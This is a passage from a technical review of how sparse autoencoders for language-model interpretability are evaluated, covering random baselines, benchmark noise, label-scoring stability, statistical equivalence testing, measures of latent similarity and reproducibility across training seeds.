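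A transformer with random weights still gives every token its own vector, so its activations carry information about the text. A latent that fires on the word "stop" may reflect only that information, rather than anything the model learned. The baseline for a claim that the *model* learned the structure is therefore an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights. A partly or fully random SAE is the baseline for a claim that training the *SAE* found the structure.

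Both kinds of result show that a high score doesn't prove an SAE's latents are the model's features. They don't show that the latents of trained SAEs are meaningless, since a test that a random dictionary also passes isn't evidence for or against the trained one. They also don't undermine evidence about a particular latent, such as an ablation that has a larger effect than equal-sized edits in other directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the frozen baselines on the same data as any new SAE and examining the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each measure separately.

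### A test with known features

No one knows the true feature directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

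In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

It is hard to say which of these results carry over to language models. On Gemma's activations, frozen versions of the TopK SAE came about as close to the trained version as frozen versions of the other types did to theirs, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple setup. The other types' failures could be artefacts too. They also ran all four types on SynthSAEBench, where the Matryoshka SAE matched the true features worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best on that benchmark, so the ranking seems to depend on the training settings. The experiment does establish that an SAE can explain most of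 the variance and still miss nearly every feature.

### How much benchmark scores vary

SAEBench is a widely used set of benchmarks for SAEs. Chanin audited six of its measures: interpretability, causal editing, two versions of sparse probing, and two based on ablation, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). SCR ablates the latents tied to a misleading cue, such as gender, and measures how much less a biased classifier of professions then relies on that cue. TPP ablates the latents tied to one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

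Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation seed. If s is the standard deviation of a measure's scores over those runs, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the single-run scores of two SAEs have to differ by about 2.78 × s√2, or 3.93s, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

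| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ablating 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, ablating 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, ablating 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

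By this standard, a probing gap of 0.72 against 0.69 would be too small to interpret if each score came from one run on the five datasets. Averaging three runs for each SAE lowers the multiplier to 2.27 and the threshold to about 0.02. (Chanin's text gives 1.6, which leaves out a factor of √2 from its own formula.)

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features, then checked whether each measure ranked the SAEs in the same order as their match with those features. Probing usually did fairly well. TPP, at its standard setting of 10 latents, had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the true match. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

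The remaining test tracked scores during training on Gemma 2 2B. Scores on a sensible measure should rise during training, but both SCR and TPP scores fell with 500 latents. SCR scores also fell at the measure's standard setting for two of the four SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

The other metrics did better, but that doesn't show they are reliable. Probing on artificial data gave nearly every SAE a score above 0.99 when each test concept was a single feature and the probe could use 16 latents, so the scores hardly distinguished good SAEs from one another. Chanin could not compare interpretability scores with known features, because artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe.

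### Scores for individual labels

The low noise of 0.004 for automatic interpretability applies to an average over 1,000 latents. Averaging that many independent scores divides their noise by about 32, so the scores of individual latents can be far less stable.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the body of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

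ICC = V(between latents) / (V(between latents) + V(within latents))

An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means that a latent's score in one run does not predict its rank in the next. When the team drew new example passages, the ICC for simulation was −0.02 in Pythia and −0.05 in Apertus (estimates can fall slightly below zero). The ICC was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. When the labels were reworded, simulation scores stayed consistent, with ICCs of 0.86 and 0.93, but the ICCs for fuzzing were only 0.24 and 0.27.

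For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Someone who picks the best-scoring latents for closer study may therefore be choosing latents that scored well by luck. The ICC can also be low because the latents hardly differ in quality, but in that case there is also little reason to prefer the top ten.

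Together, the choices in the scoring procedure accounted for more variance than the type of SAE did, on every score and in both models. For simulation scores in Pythia, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Some of the effect of changing the body of text may be real, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text. The study used one layer per model and one scoring model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The results are still a good reason not to compare interpretability scores from papers that used different procedures. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with new draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning.

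Labels also have a chance baseline, which can be high. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs (the test with highlighted tokens) stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents. The runs covered 500 latents of GPT-2 small. Each passage was 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the passages that activated the latent, the activation was strongest on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted gets a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

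Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were highlighted, so Chen reconstructed the highlights from the site's code. If the highlights in negative examples were at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not significantly better than the language models. Another rule only counts the highlighted tokens, so it doesn't depend on their positions, and it scores 0.969.

The high score is not evidence that the language models read the label, but none of this shows that they took the shortcut. They rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few examples where it gives the wrong answer (16 per scoring model). Chen got better evidence from passages where the strongest activation could fall anywhere. On these, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331. The correlation dropped to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among latents, and the best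 rule based only on position reached 0.015.

### What counts as one observation

A benchmark may test an SAE on a million tokens, but the strength of that evidence depends on the unit of replication, which is whatever must be produced again independently for a result to count as repeated. For a claim that one particular SAE reconstructs web text well, the unit is a new passage of text. For a claim that recipe A produces better SAEs than recipe B, the unit is a trained SAE, because two SAEs from the same recipe can differ by chance.

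Suppose that SAEs trained by one recipe with different SAE seeds have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose also that the benchmark marks each token right or wrong, which gives a standard deviation of at most 0.5 per token. If researchers train m SAEs and test each on n tokens, the standard error of the recipe's average score is

√(0.02²/m + 0.5²/(mn))

For one SAE and a million tokens, the standard error is 0.02. The tokens contribute only 0.0005, and adding more of them can't bring the total below 0.02. Using ten SAEs with 10,000 tokens each reduces the standard error to 0.0065 with a tenth as many tokens overall.

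Researchers who count tokens as units would report an error of 0.0005, which is 40 times too small. If they trained two SAEs with the *same* recipe and tested the difference at the 5% level, they would find a "significant" difference about 96% of the time. In practice the problem is even worse, because tokens from the same passage are not independent.

In an example from real SAEs, Chanin's audit compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds and measured at nine points during training. That gives 108 scores per measure from only 12 SAEs. For one-latent probing on the five datasets, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variance, the SAE seed for 71% and the point in training for 24%. The variant's share exceeded 20% on only seven of the 34 measures. Pure noise produces a share above 20% in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations.

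On nine of 34 measures, each of the three seeds had a different winning variant. Picking winners at random would produce this result on about 13 measures (37.5%), so Chanin treats the count as an illustration and relies on the variance shares.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

Chen also tested whether the shortcut in the stored passages changes which latents score best. The test, on 49 latents, did not show that it does, but Chen warns that this does not establish "no ranking harm". A study can fail to find a difference because the difference is tiny or because the study is too small and noisy to detect it. Treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference would therefore favor studies that collect little data.

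To show that two quantities are effectively the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They fix a margin δ before measuring, then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of −δ or lower and the other to rule out a difference of δ or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

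Suppose that the margin is 0.02, that scores vary between SAEs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that recipe A beats recipe B by 0.005 on average. With five SAEs per recipe, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2/5) = 0.0126. The test statistics are

(0.005 + 0.02) / 0.0126 = 1.98 and (0.02 − 0.005) / 0.0126 = 1.19

Each has to exceed 1.86. The data therefore rule out that A is worse by 0.02, but not that it is better by 0.02. With the same averages and more SAEs, the result changes:

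| SAEs per recipe | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.019 to 0.029 | Not significant | Equivalence not shown |
| 20 | −0.006 to 0.016 | Not significant | Equivalent within 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.003 to 0.007 | Significant | Equivalent within 0.02 |

The ordinary test gives the same result with 5 SAEs as with 20, but only the study with 20 supports a claim of equivalence. With 500 SAEs, the difference is real but too small to matter.

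Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. For causal editing, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.728 and the trained ones 0.720, with standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.049 over three seeds. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.07 to 0.09, so the data don't establish a match within 0.02. Their main argument doesn't require a match, because a score that high from SAEs tied to random directions is enough to refute the idea that a high editing score proves the directions are the model's own.

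Researchers have to base the margin on the purpose of the comparison rather than on the noise. If they used Chanin's smallest reliable differences as margins, SCR with 500 latents would get a margin of 0.086 and probing on 113 datasets one of 0.004, so larger differences would count as equivalent on noisier measures. A team that wants to replace an SAE with one that needs less compute might instead accept one more error per 100 classifications, which gives a margin of 0.01. A claim about how many features a layer can hold needs a margin in different units. It also helps to compare the margin with the chance baseline. In Chanin's test of probing with five latents, the trained SAE beat the random one by only 0.11, so a margin of 0.05, though small on a scale from 0 to 1, would let an SAE lose nearly half of that advantage and still count as equivalent.

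## When two latents count as the same feature

Two SAEs trained at the same place in the same model write into the same activation space, so researchers can compare their latents pair by pair. Any claim that two SAEs contain the same features starts from these pairs. Two latents can match in the direction they write, the tokens they fire on, or how removing them changes the model's output, but latents that match in one respect may still differ in the others.

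### Three similarities

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for each respect. Let latent j belong to one SAE and latent k to the other. Latent j has activation z_j on a given token and writes along the unit vector d_j. All means are over the tokens of a stated body of text.

Decoder cosine compares the directions:

d_j · d_k

Co-activation compares the firing:

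mean(z_j z_k) / √(mean(z_j²) × mean(z_k²))

Causal similarity compares what happens to an output F, such as the model's scores for the next token, when someone removes each latent from the activation vector x. Removing latent j changes the output by e_j = F(x − z_j d_j) − F(x), and the similarity is

mean(e_j · e_k) / √(mean(‖e_j‖²) × mean(‖e_k‖²))

All three similarity measures are cosines, taken respectively between two directions, two lists of activations, and two lists of output changes. A value of 1 therefore means that the two are the same apart from overall size. For example, two latents can have a causal similarity of 1 even if removing one has ten times the effect of removing the other.

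Co-activation differs from an ordinary correlation in that it is computed without subtracting the means, so its chance baseline depends on how often the latents fire. If two latents fire independently, each at strength 1 on a share p of tokens, their co-activation is p²/p = p. That is 0.01 if they fire on 1% of tokens and 0.9 if they fire on 90%.

### Direction and firing are independent

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and co-activation do not constrain each other, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Four tokens are enough to show this. Suppose activations have two coordinates and an SAE has four latents, where p and q both write (1, 0), r writes (0, 1), and s writes (0, −1).

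| Token | Activation vector | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, −2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce these values, for example with p = ReLU(½x₁ + ½x₂) and q = ReLU(½x₁ − ½x₂). The reconstruction is exact on every token. On token 4, it is 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, −1) = (2, −2).

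Suppose a second SAE has learned the same four latents, and we compare p in the first SAE with q and r in the second. Latents p and q have the same decoder direction but never fire together, so their decoder cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0. Latents p and r have perpendicular decoder directions but identical activations, so their decoder cosine is 0 and their co-activation is (1 + 4)/√(5 × 5) = 1.

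This shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common. Training with an L1 penalty would tend to merge p and r, for the same reason that it produces absorption.

### How both relate to causal similarity

When a removal is small, its effect is roughly −z_j J d_j, where J is the matrix of slopes that gives the change in the output for a small change in each activation coordinate. If J is also the same on every token, Suvorikova and colleagues show that causal similarity splits into two factors:

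co-activation × cosine(J d_j, J d_k)

The second factor compares the two directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. It can't exceed 1, so under these conditions two latents that rarely fire together can't have a high causal similarity. The causal similarity of p and q is 0, even though they write the same direction.

The transformation can make perpendicular directions equivalent. If the output is x₁ + x₂, removing either p or r from token 1 lowers the output by 1, so their causal similarity is 1. If the output is x₁ − x₂, removing p lowers the output and removing r raises it, so their causal similarity is −1.

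Ablation can also distinguish latents whose decoder directions are nearly parallel. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, removing one latent pushes the output up and removing the other pushes it down. A strict threshold on decoder cosine does not rule this out, because the output may depend only on the small component in which the directions differ.

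Both conditions are demanding for a language model. Suppose that j and k write the same direction, j fires equally on two tokens, and k fires on only one of them. Their co-activation is 0.71. If the output responds to that direction only on the token they share, J is not constant, and the two removals have identical effects. Causal similarity is then 1, above the limit that the simple formula would set. (Suvorikova and colleagues give a more general limit, which weights each token by how strongly the output responds there.)

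The approximation also fails for large removals. For example, the output F(x) = x − 2x³ has a slope of 1 at x = 0. Based on that slope, removing an activation of 1 should lower the output by 1, but the output rises by 1. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error, but their bound requires a limit on how sharply the output curves along the whole path from the original activation to the edited one. Anyone without that limit has to compute causal similarity from real removals.

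Researchers also have to decide what to hold equal when they compare effects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, kept the dictionary and a group of latents fixed and calculated the latents' activations in two ways. They used each version to try to switch Llama 3.1 8B from "is" to "are" or the reverse. The edit based on the SAE's own encoder succeeded on 175 of 304 sentences. When they gave the other edit the same total size, it failed on 11 of those 175 and succeeded on one sentence where the encoder-based edit had failed. When they scaled it to change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, the two edits had the same outcome on every sentence. This closer agreement is partly built in, because the scaling uses the same output that the test measures. The study does not compare latents across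 dictionaries, but it shows that whether two edits have "the same effect" can depend on how researchers set their strength.

### Splits, absorption and thresholds

In practice, researchers often count two latents as the same if a similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a latent in one SAE fires at strength 1 on four tokens, and a second SAE has four latents that write the same direction and each fire at strength 1 on one of those tokens. Together they do exactly what the single latent does. Yet the co-activation between the single latent and each part is

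(1/4) / √(1 × 1/4) = 0.5

A part that carries a share s of the original latent's mean squared activation has a co-activation of √s with it. A researcher who requires a co-activation of 0.7 would conclude that the latent split into four parts has no counterpart, although the split is perfect. The sum of the four parts' activations has a co-activation of 1 with the original, so the comparison has to allow a latent to match a group. Suvorikova and colleagues compare whole dictionaries this way using optimal transport, which can spread one latent's weight over several counterparts.

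Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would also match two latents that each fire on two tokens but share only one. Their co-activation is 0.5, but neither is part of the other. Researchers can distinguish this case from a split by checking whether the narrower latent ever fires without the broader one.

Two latents can also pass a high similarity threshold and still fire on different inputs. Suppose the "starts with S" latent in one SAE fires on every S-word, while the corresponding latent in another SAE has lost a tenth of its squared activation to more specific latents through absorption. In the idealised absorption model that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, the two general latents have a co-activation of √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and a decoder cosine of 1. They would count as the same feature under most thresholds, although the second doesn't fire on some S-words, such as "short".

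Similarity above a threshold is not transitive, although sameness normally is. If latents A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the cosine similarity of A and C can be as low as 0.62. This lack of transitivity affects all three measures and matters whenever someone links latents across three or more dictionaries.

Co-activation and causal similarity also depend on the evaluation text. If that text contains only one of the four tokens in the split example, the original latent and the part that fires on that token have a co-activation of 1 and look identical.

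### Where matching latents fire hardest

Two latents can have similar decoder directions but fire hardest on different tokens. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, tested how often this happens in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Noël compared two pairs of released dictionaries. The dictionaries in each pair came from the same layer but differed in width or sparsity. Noël matched latents that were each other's nearest neighbour by decoder cosine, with a cosine above 0.70. The median cosine between matched latents was 0.90 in one pair of dictionaries and 0.87 in the other. When Noël ran text through the model, the matched latents fired hardest on the same token in 42.7% and 38.8% of cases, respectively.

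Agreement rose with cosine similarity, from about 11% for latents with a cosine between 0.50 and 0.60 to 60.2% and 52.3% for those above 0.90. Across all 15 pairings of six released dictionaries, average agreement ranged from 30% to 48%.

The remaining latents may still fire on the same text, because a small difference in activation can change which token ranks first. Two latents with activations of (10, 9.8, 0, 0) and (9.8, 10, 0, 0) on four tokens have different top tokens but a co-activation of 0.9998. The latents in the released dictionaries fired on a median of 103 tokens in the evaluation text, so many of them probably had several tokens with activations close to the maximum. Noël also compared the latents' six strongest positions. The average overlap, measured as shared positions divided by all positions in either set, was 0.404 and 0.361, which corresponds to sharing between three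 and four of the six. This is better evidence of a real difference, but it covers only each latent's strongest activations. Co-activation over all the tokens would show more directly whether the latents fire on the same text.

Researchers often measure the effect of ablating a latent at its top token, where it activates most strongly. If that token differs between two dictionaries, comparing the effects mixes a difference between latents with a difference between tokens. To separate these two differences, Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that any given latent, such as latent 500, began the same in each. The SAEs differed in one training choice each, such as the learning rate or the order of the data.

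Noël then calculated how much of the variance in ablation effects came from differences between SAEs on particular latents. With each SAE measured at its own top tokens, this share was 7.6% for Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% for Gemma 3 1B. With all six measured at the same tokens, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so the Gemma 3 1B result depends partly on the rule.

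On Gemma 2 2B, a latent had the same top token in a given pair of these six SAEs 13.9% of the time. Choosing each top token at random from the tokens where the latent fires would give 3.5%. That baseline doesn't apply to the released dictionaries, because they fire on different numbers of tokens. Agreement also fell as Noël added text, from 18.1% on the smallest collection to 10.0% on one 16 times larger, so all of the percentages depend on the amount of text as well as the pair of SAEs. The controlled comparison covers only latents that fired in all six SAEs at a common token, and both models are from the Gemma family.

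Causal similarity, as Suvorikova and colleagues define it, avoids the problem by evaluating both latents on the same tokens. It also compares the kind of change each latent causes, which ablation scores often leave out. If removing one latent makes "Paris" more likely and removing another makes "Tokyo" more likely by the same amount, a score that measures only the size of the change can be identical for both.

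### A matching direction with a silent encoder

A more extreme failure is a latent that matches a feature's direction but never fires. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such latents using a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. The model represented 22 of them and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction, ignoring the sign. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and checked whether its latent fired.

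In a good SAE, all 22 features passed the threshold, but two of the matched latents never fired for their feature, despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 features passed, and three had matched latents that never fired for them.

The abstract's much higher figure of 77% for the poor SAE is 17 of the 22 matched pairs in an earlier run, including pairs below the 0.90 threshold. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above it. The counts of 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 come from a later, more reproducible run and are the better estimates, though each describes a single SAE.

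All five latents were silent for the same reason. The toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, g and −g, and the SAE learned one latent for each such pair, with a direction close to g. When the −g feature is present, the dot product with g is negative, so ReLU sets the latent's activation to zero. The cosine looked perfect only because Bal's matching ignored the sign. The decoder cosine that Suvorikova and colleagues define keeps the sign and would be close to −1 for these five, so they would not count as matches.

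The audit is therefore a strong argument for keeping the sign, but weaker evidence against decoder cosine itself. One other case in the later run, with a cosine of 0.924, didn't involve opposites. Its latent was left out because TopK selected others instead. The case met the criteria on Windows but not on Linux, because tiny rounding differences changed which latents TopK kept.

The silent latents could still steer the model. When Bal forced on the two silent latents in the good SAE with a negative sign, they raised the outputs for their respective features 310 and 203 times as much as they changed the other outputs on average. So a direction can be very effective at producing a feature even if it is useless for detecting it.

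Bal also checked a published SAE for GPT-2 small against 83 concepts. Each concept's direction was the difference between the average activations on eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts reached a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of them had a silent latent, so the true rate of silent latents among such matches could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. One latent was the nearest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which shows that the nearest match can mean very little when no latent is close. The audit matches latents to features, not to latents in another SAE, but a latent that never fires can mislead in either comparison.

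### Latents that feed one another

Some researchers use decoder cosine to trace how a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in the next. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested this in Pythia-160M in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked for sets of three latents: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in layer 8's MLP output, and a target in the residual stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution on tokens where both it and the layer 7 latent were active, then encoded the result again. They called the effect strong if the target's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

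Of 262,735 candidate sets, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. In 88.0% of those, the target had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both of the other latents, so a search for high cosines would have missed them. A low cosine was therefore poor evidence that latents were unconnected. A high cosine was a good sign of a connection, though, since the effect was strong in 70.2% of cases where the MLP latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7.

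Removing an MLP latent changes the target latent's input by the MLP latent's activation times the dot product of its direction with the target's encoder row. The target's decoder direction does not affect this change. A large activation can make up for poor alignment, so an activation of 20 with a dot product of 0.2 has the same effect as an activation of 4 with a dot product of 1.

The threshold for a strong effect may also be low. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests, a latent that fires at strength 1 on 1% of tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A change of 0.2 would then count as strong.

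The result was weaker in a check on Gemma 3 4B, where 53.6% of the strong sets had both cosines below 0.7, and ranking by the cosine between the MLP latent and the target found 68.2% of the strong sets. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates in that model. They also studied cause and effect rather than whether two latents are the same, and a cause need not resemble its effect. The study is evidence against treating a missing cosine match as a missing connection, but it provides little evidence about pairs with a high cosine.

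### The case for decoder cosine

Despite these failures, decoder cosine is a sensible place to start because it needs only the SAEs' weights. For two dictionaries of 16,384 latents, one matrix multiplication gives all 268 million cosines. Co-activation requires running text through the model and both SAEs, and causal similarity requires further runs with each latent removed.

Computing the cosine between two latents' directions requires no text, so two teams with the same SAEs get the same values. The teams can also match latents for a topic missing from their evaluation text, where co-activation would be undefined. A high cosine is also very unlikely by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the closest to a given latent would typically have a cosine of about 0.08. Real activations don't fill the space evenly, which raises that baseline, but hardly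 to 0.9.

Decoder cosine also correlates with how specific a latent's causal effect is. Among latents that fired in Bal's good SAE, cosine with the true feature correlated at 0.86 with the log of causal specificity, which is how much more ablating the latent changes the matched feature's output than the outputs of other features. In the poor SAE, the correlation was 0.47. Bal concludes that cosine is least reliable in bad dictionaries, where a check is most needed. This is plausible, but Bal compared only one SAE of each kind, and with 18 pairs, the correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.77.

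Researchers can use decoder cosine similarity to find candidate matches, then measure co-activation and causal similarity only for those. This saves a lot of computation, but it can't show that a latent has no counterpart, because the search would miss latents that have the same effect but a different decoder direction.

### Wording for each similarity

Researchers who report a match should name the measure they used and, for co-activation and causal similarity, the text they computed it on. The table shows what claim a value of 0.95 supports for each measure.

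| Measure | Sentence it supports | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | "The two latents write nearly the same direction." | The tokens they fire on, and their effect on the output |
| Co-activation | "On this text, the two latents' activations are nearly proportional." | The directions they write, and their firing on other text |
| Causal similarity | "On this text, removing either latent changes this output in nearly the same way, apart from a constant factor." | The size of the effect, other outputs, and what happens under steering |

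If a pair scores high on all three, with effects of similar size, we can reasonably say that the two SAEs learned the same latent, at least for the text and output tested. Calling it the same feature also makes a claim about the model. For example, two SAEs trained with the same sparsity rule could both learn a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short", but their agreement would not mean that the model itself has that exception.

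## How much of a dictionary returns when it is trained again

If an SAE's latents are the model's features, training the SAE again on the same activations should produce the same latents. Researchers test this by keeping the model, layer, data and settings fixed and changing only the SAE's seed, which sets its starting weights. In some experiments fewer than a third of the latents reappear, and in others more than 80% do. Researchers count matches in different ways, and some kinds of SAE are more reproducible than others.

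### The first counts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one to one with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

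By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, for an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42%, although they were trained on the same data in the same order.

Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The closest latent in the second SAE was for short pieces of words, with a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish such citations.

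The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them fire at once, and it rose with longer training. The number of latents that return can still grow as their share falls. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found a match under another seed for 470 of 512 latents (91.8%) in one SAE, 3,564 of 4,096 (87.0%) in a larger one, and 17,856 of 32,768 (54.5%) in the largest. The largest SAE also had by far the most latents without a match.

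### Three ways to measure reproducibility

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a measure without a threshold, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with n latents each and decoder directions a and b, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

where π is the one-to-one pairing that makes the sum largest. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Two sets of random directions of that size would score about 0.15, so the agreement is far above chance. However, Song and colleagues had picked the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 shows what is achievable and may not be typical.

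An average of 0.80 doesn't determine what share of latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair had a cosine of 0.8, all of them would pass. If 60% had a cosine of 1 and 40% had a cosine of 0.5, the average would be the same but only 60% would pass. PW-MCC also ignores the sign of the cosine, so it can make opposite directions look identical, as with Bal's silent latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead estimated how often each individual latent returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, took one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Dividing by 95 gives the latent's reappearance probability. The average was about 0.75, which is also the share of latents that one would expect two such SAEs to have in common. About 52%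 of latents were stable, meaning that they returned in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning that they returned in at most 5%. (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and width.)

Estimating how reliably an individual latent reappears requires many seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs per setting and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. A latent that reappears with probability 0.75 would pass that test 56% of the time.

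| Study | Model and width | What counts as returning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Same counterpart by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Any latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | The same, in both of two other SAEs | 64% |
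| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | No threshold; average size of the cosines | 0.80 |

The rules are only part of the difference, since the studies also used different layers, widths and amounts of training.

### Which latents return

Latents that fire often tend to return when an SAE is trained again. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, the average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the group that fired least often to 0.96 for the group that fired most often.

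In GPT-2, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. At these rates, about 38 of the 64 latents active on each token in these SAEs would be stable and only three unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed random groups of latents from the reconstruction. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones.

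Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single SAE which latents would return when it was trained again. The best individual predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Six statistics together reached 87%.

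The team had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for directions to differ between SAEs. Matched latents do fire on the same tokens, since their activations had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This is evidence against accidental matches, which are a risk in crowded regions because another SAE is likely to have *some* latent nearby. The three SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably made them easier to match.

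### L1 against TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents between training runs than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in GPT-2. Their L1 SAE, with about 62 active latents per token, had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones. It explained 0.833 of the variance, compared with 0.892 for the TopK SAE with 64 active latents.

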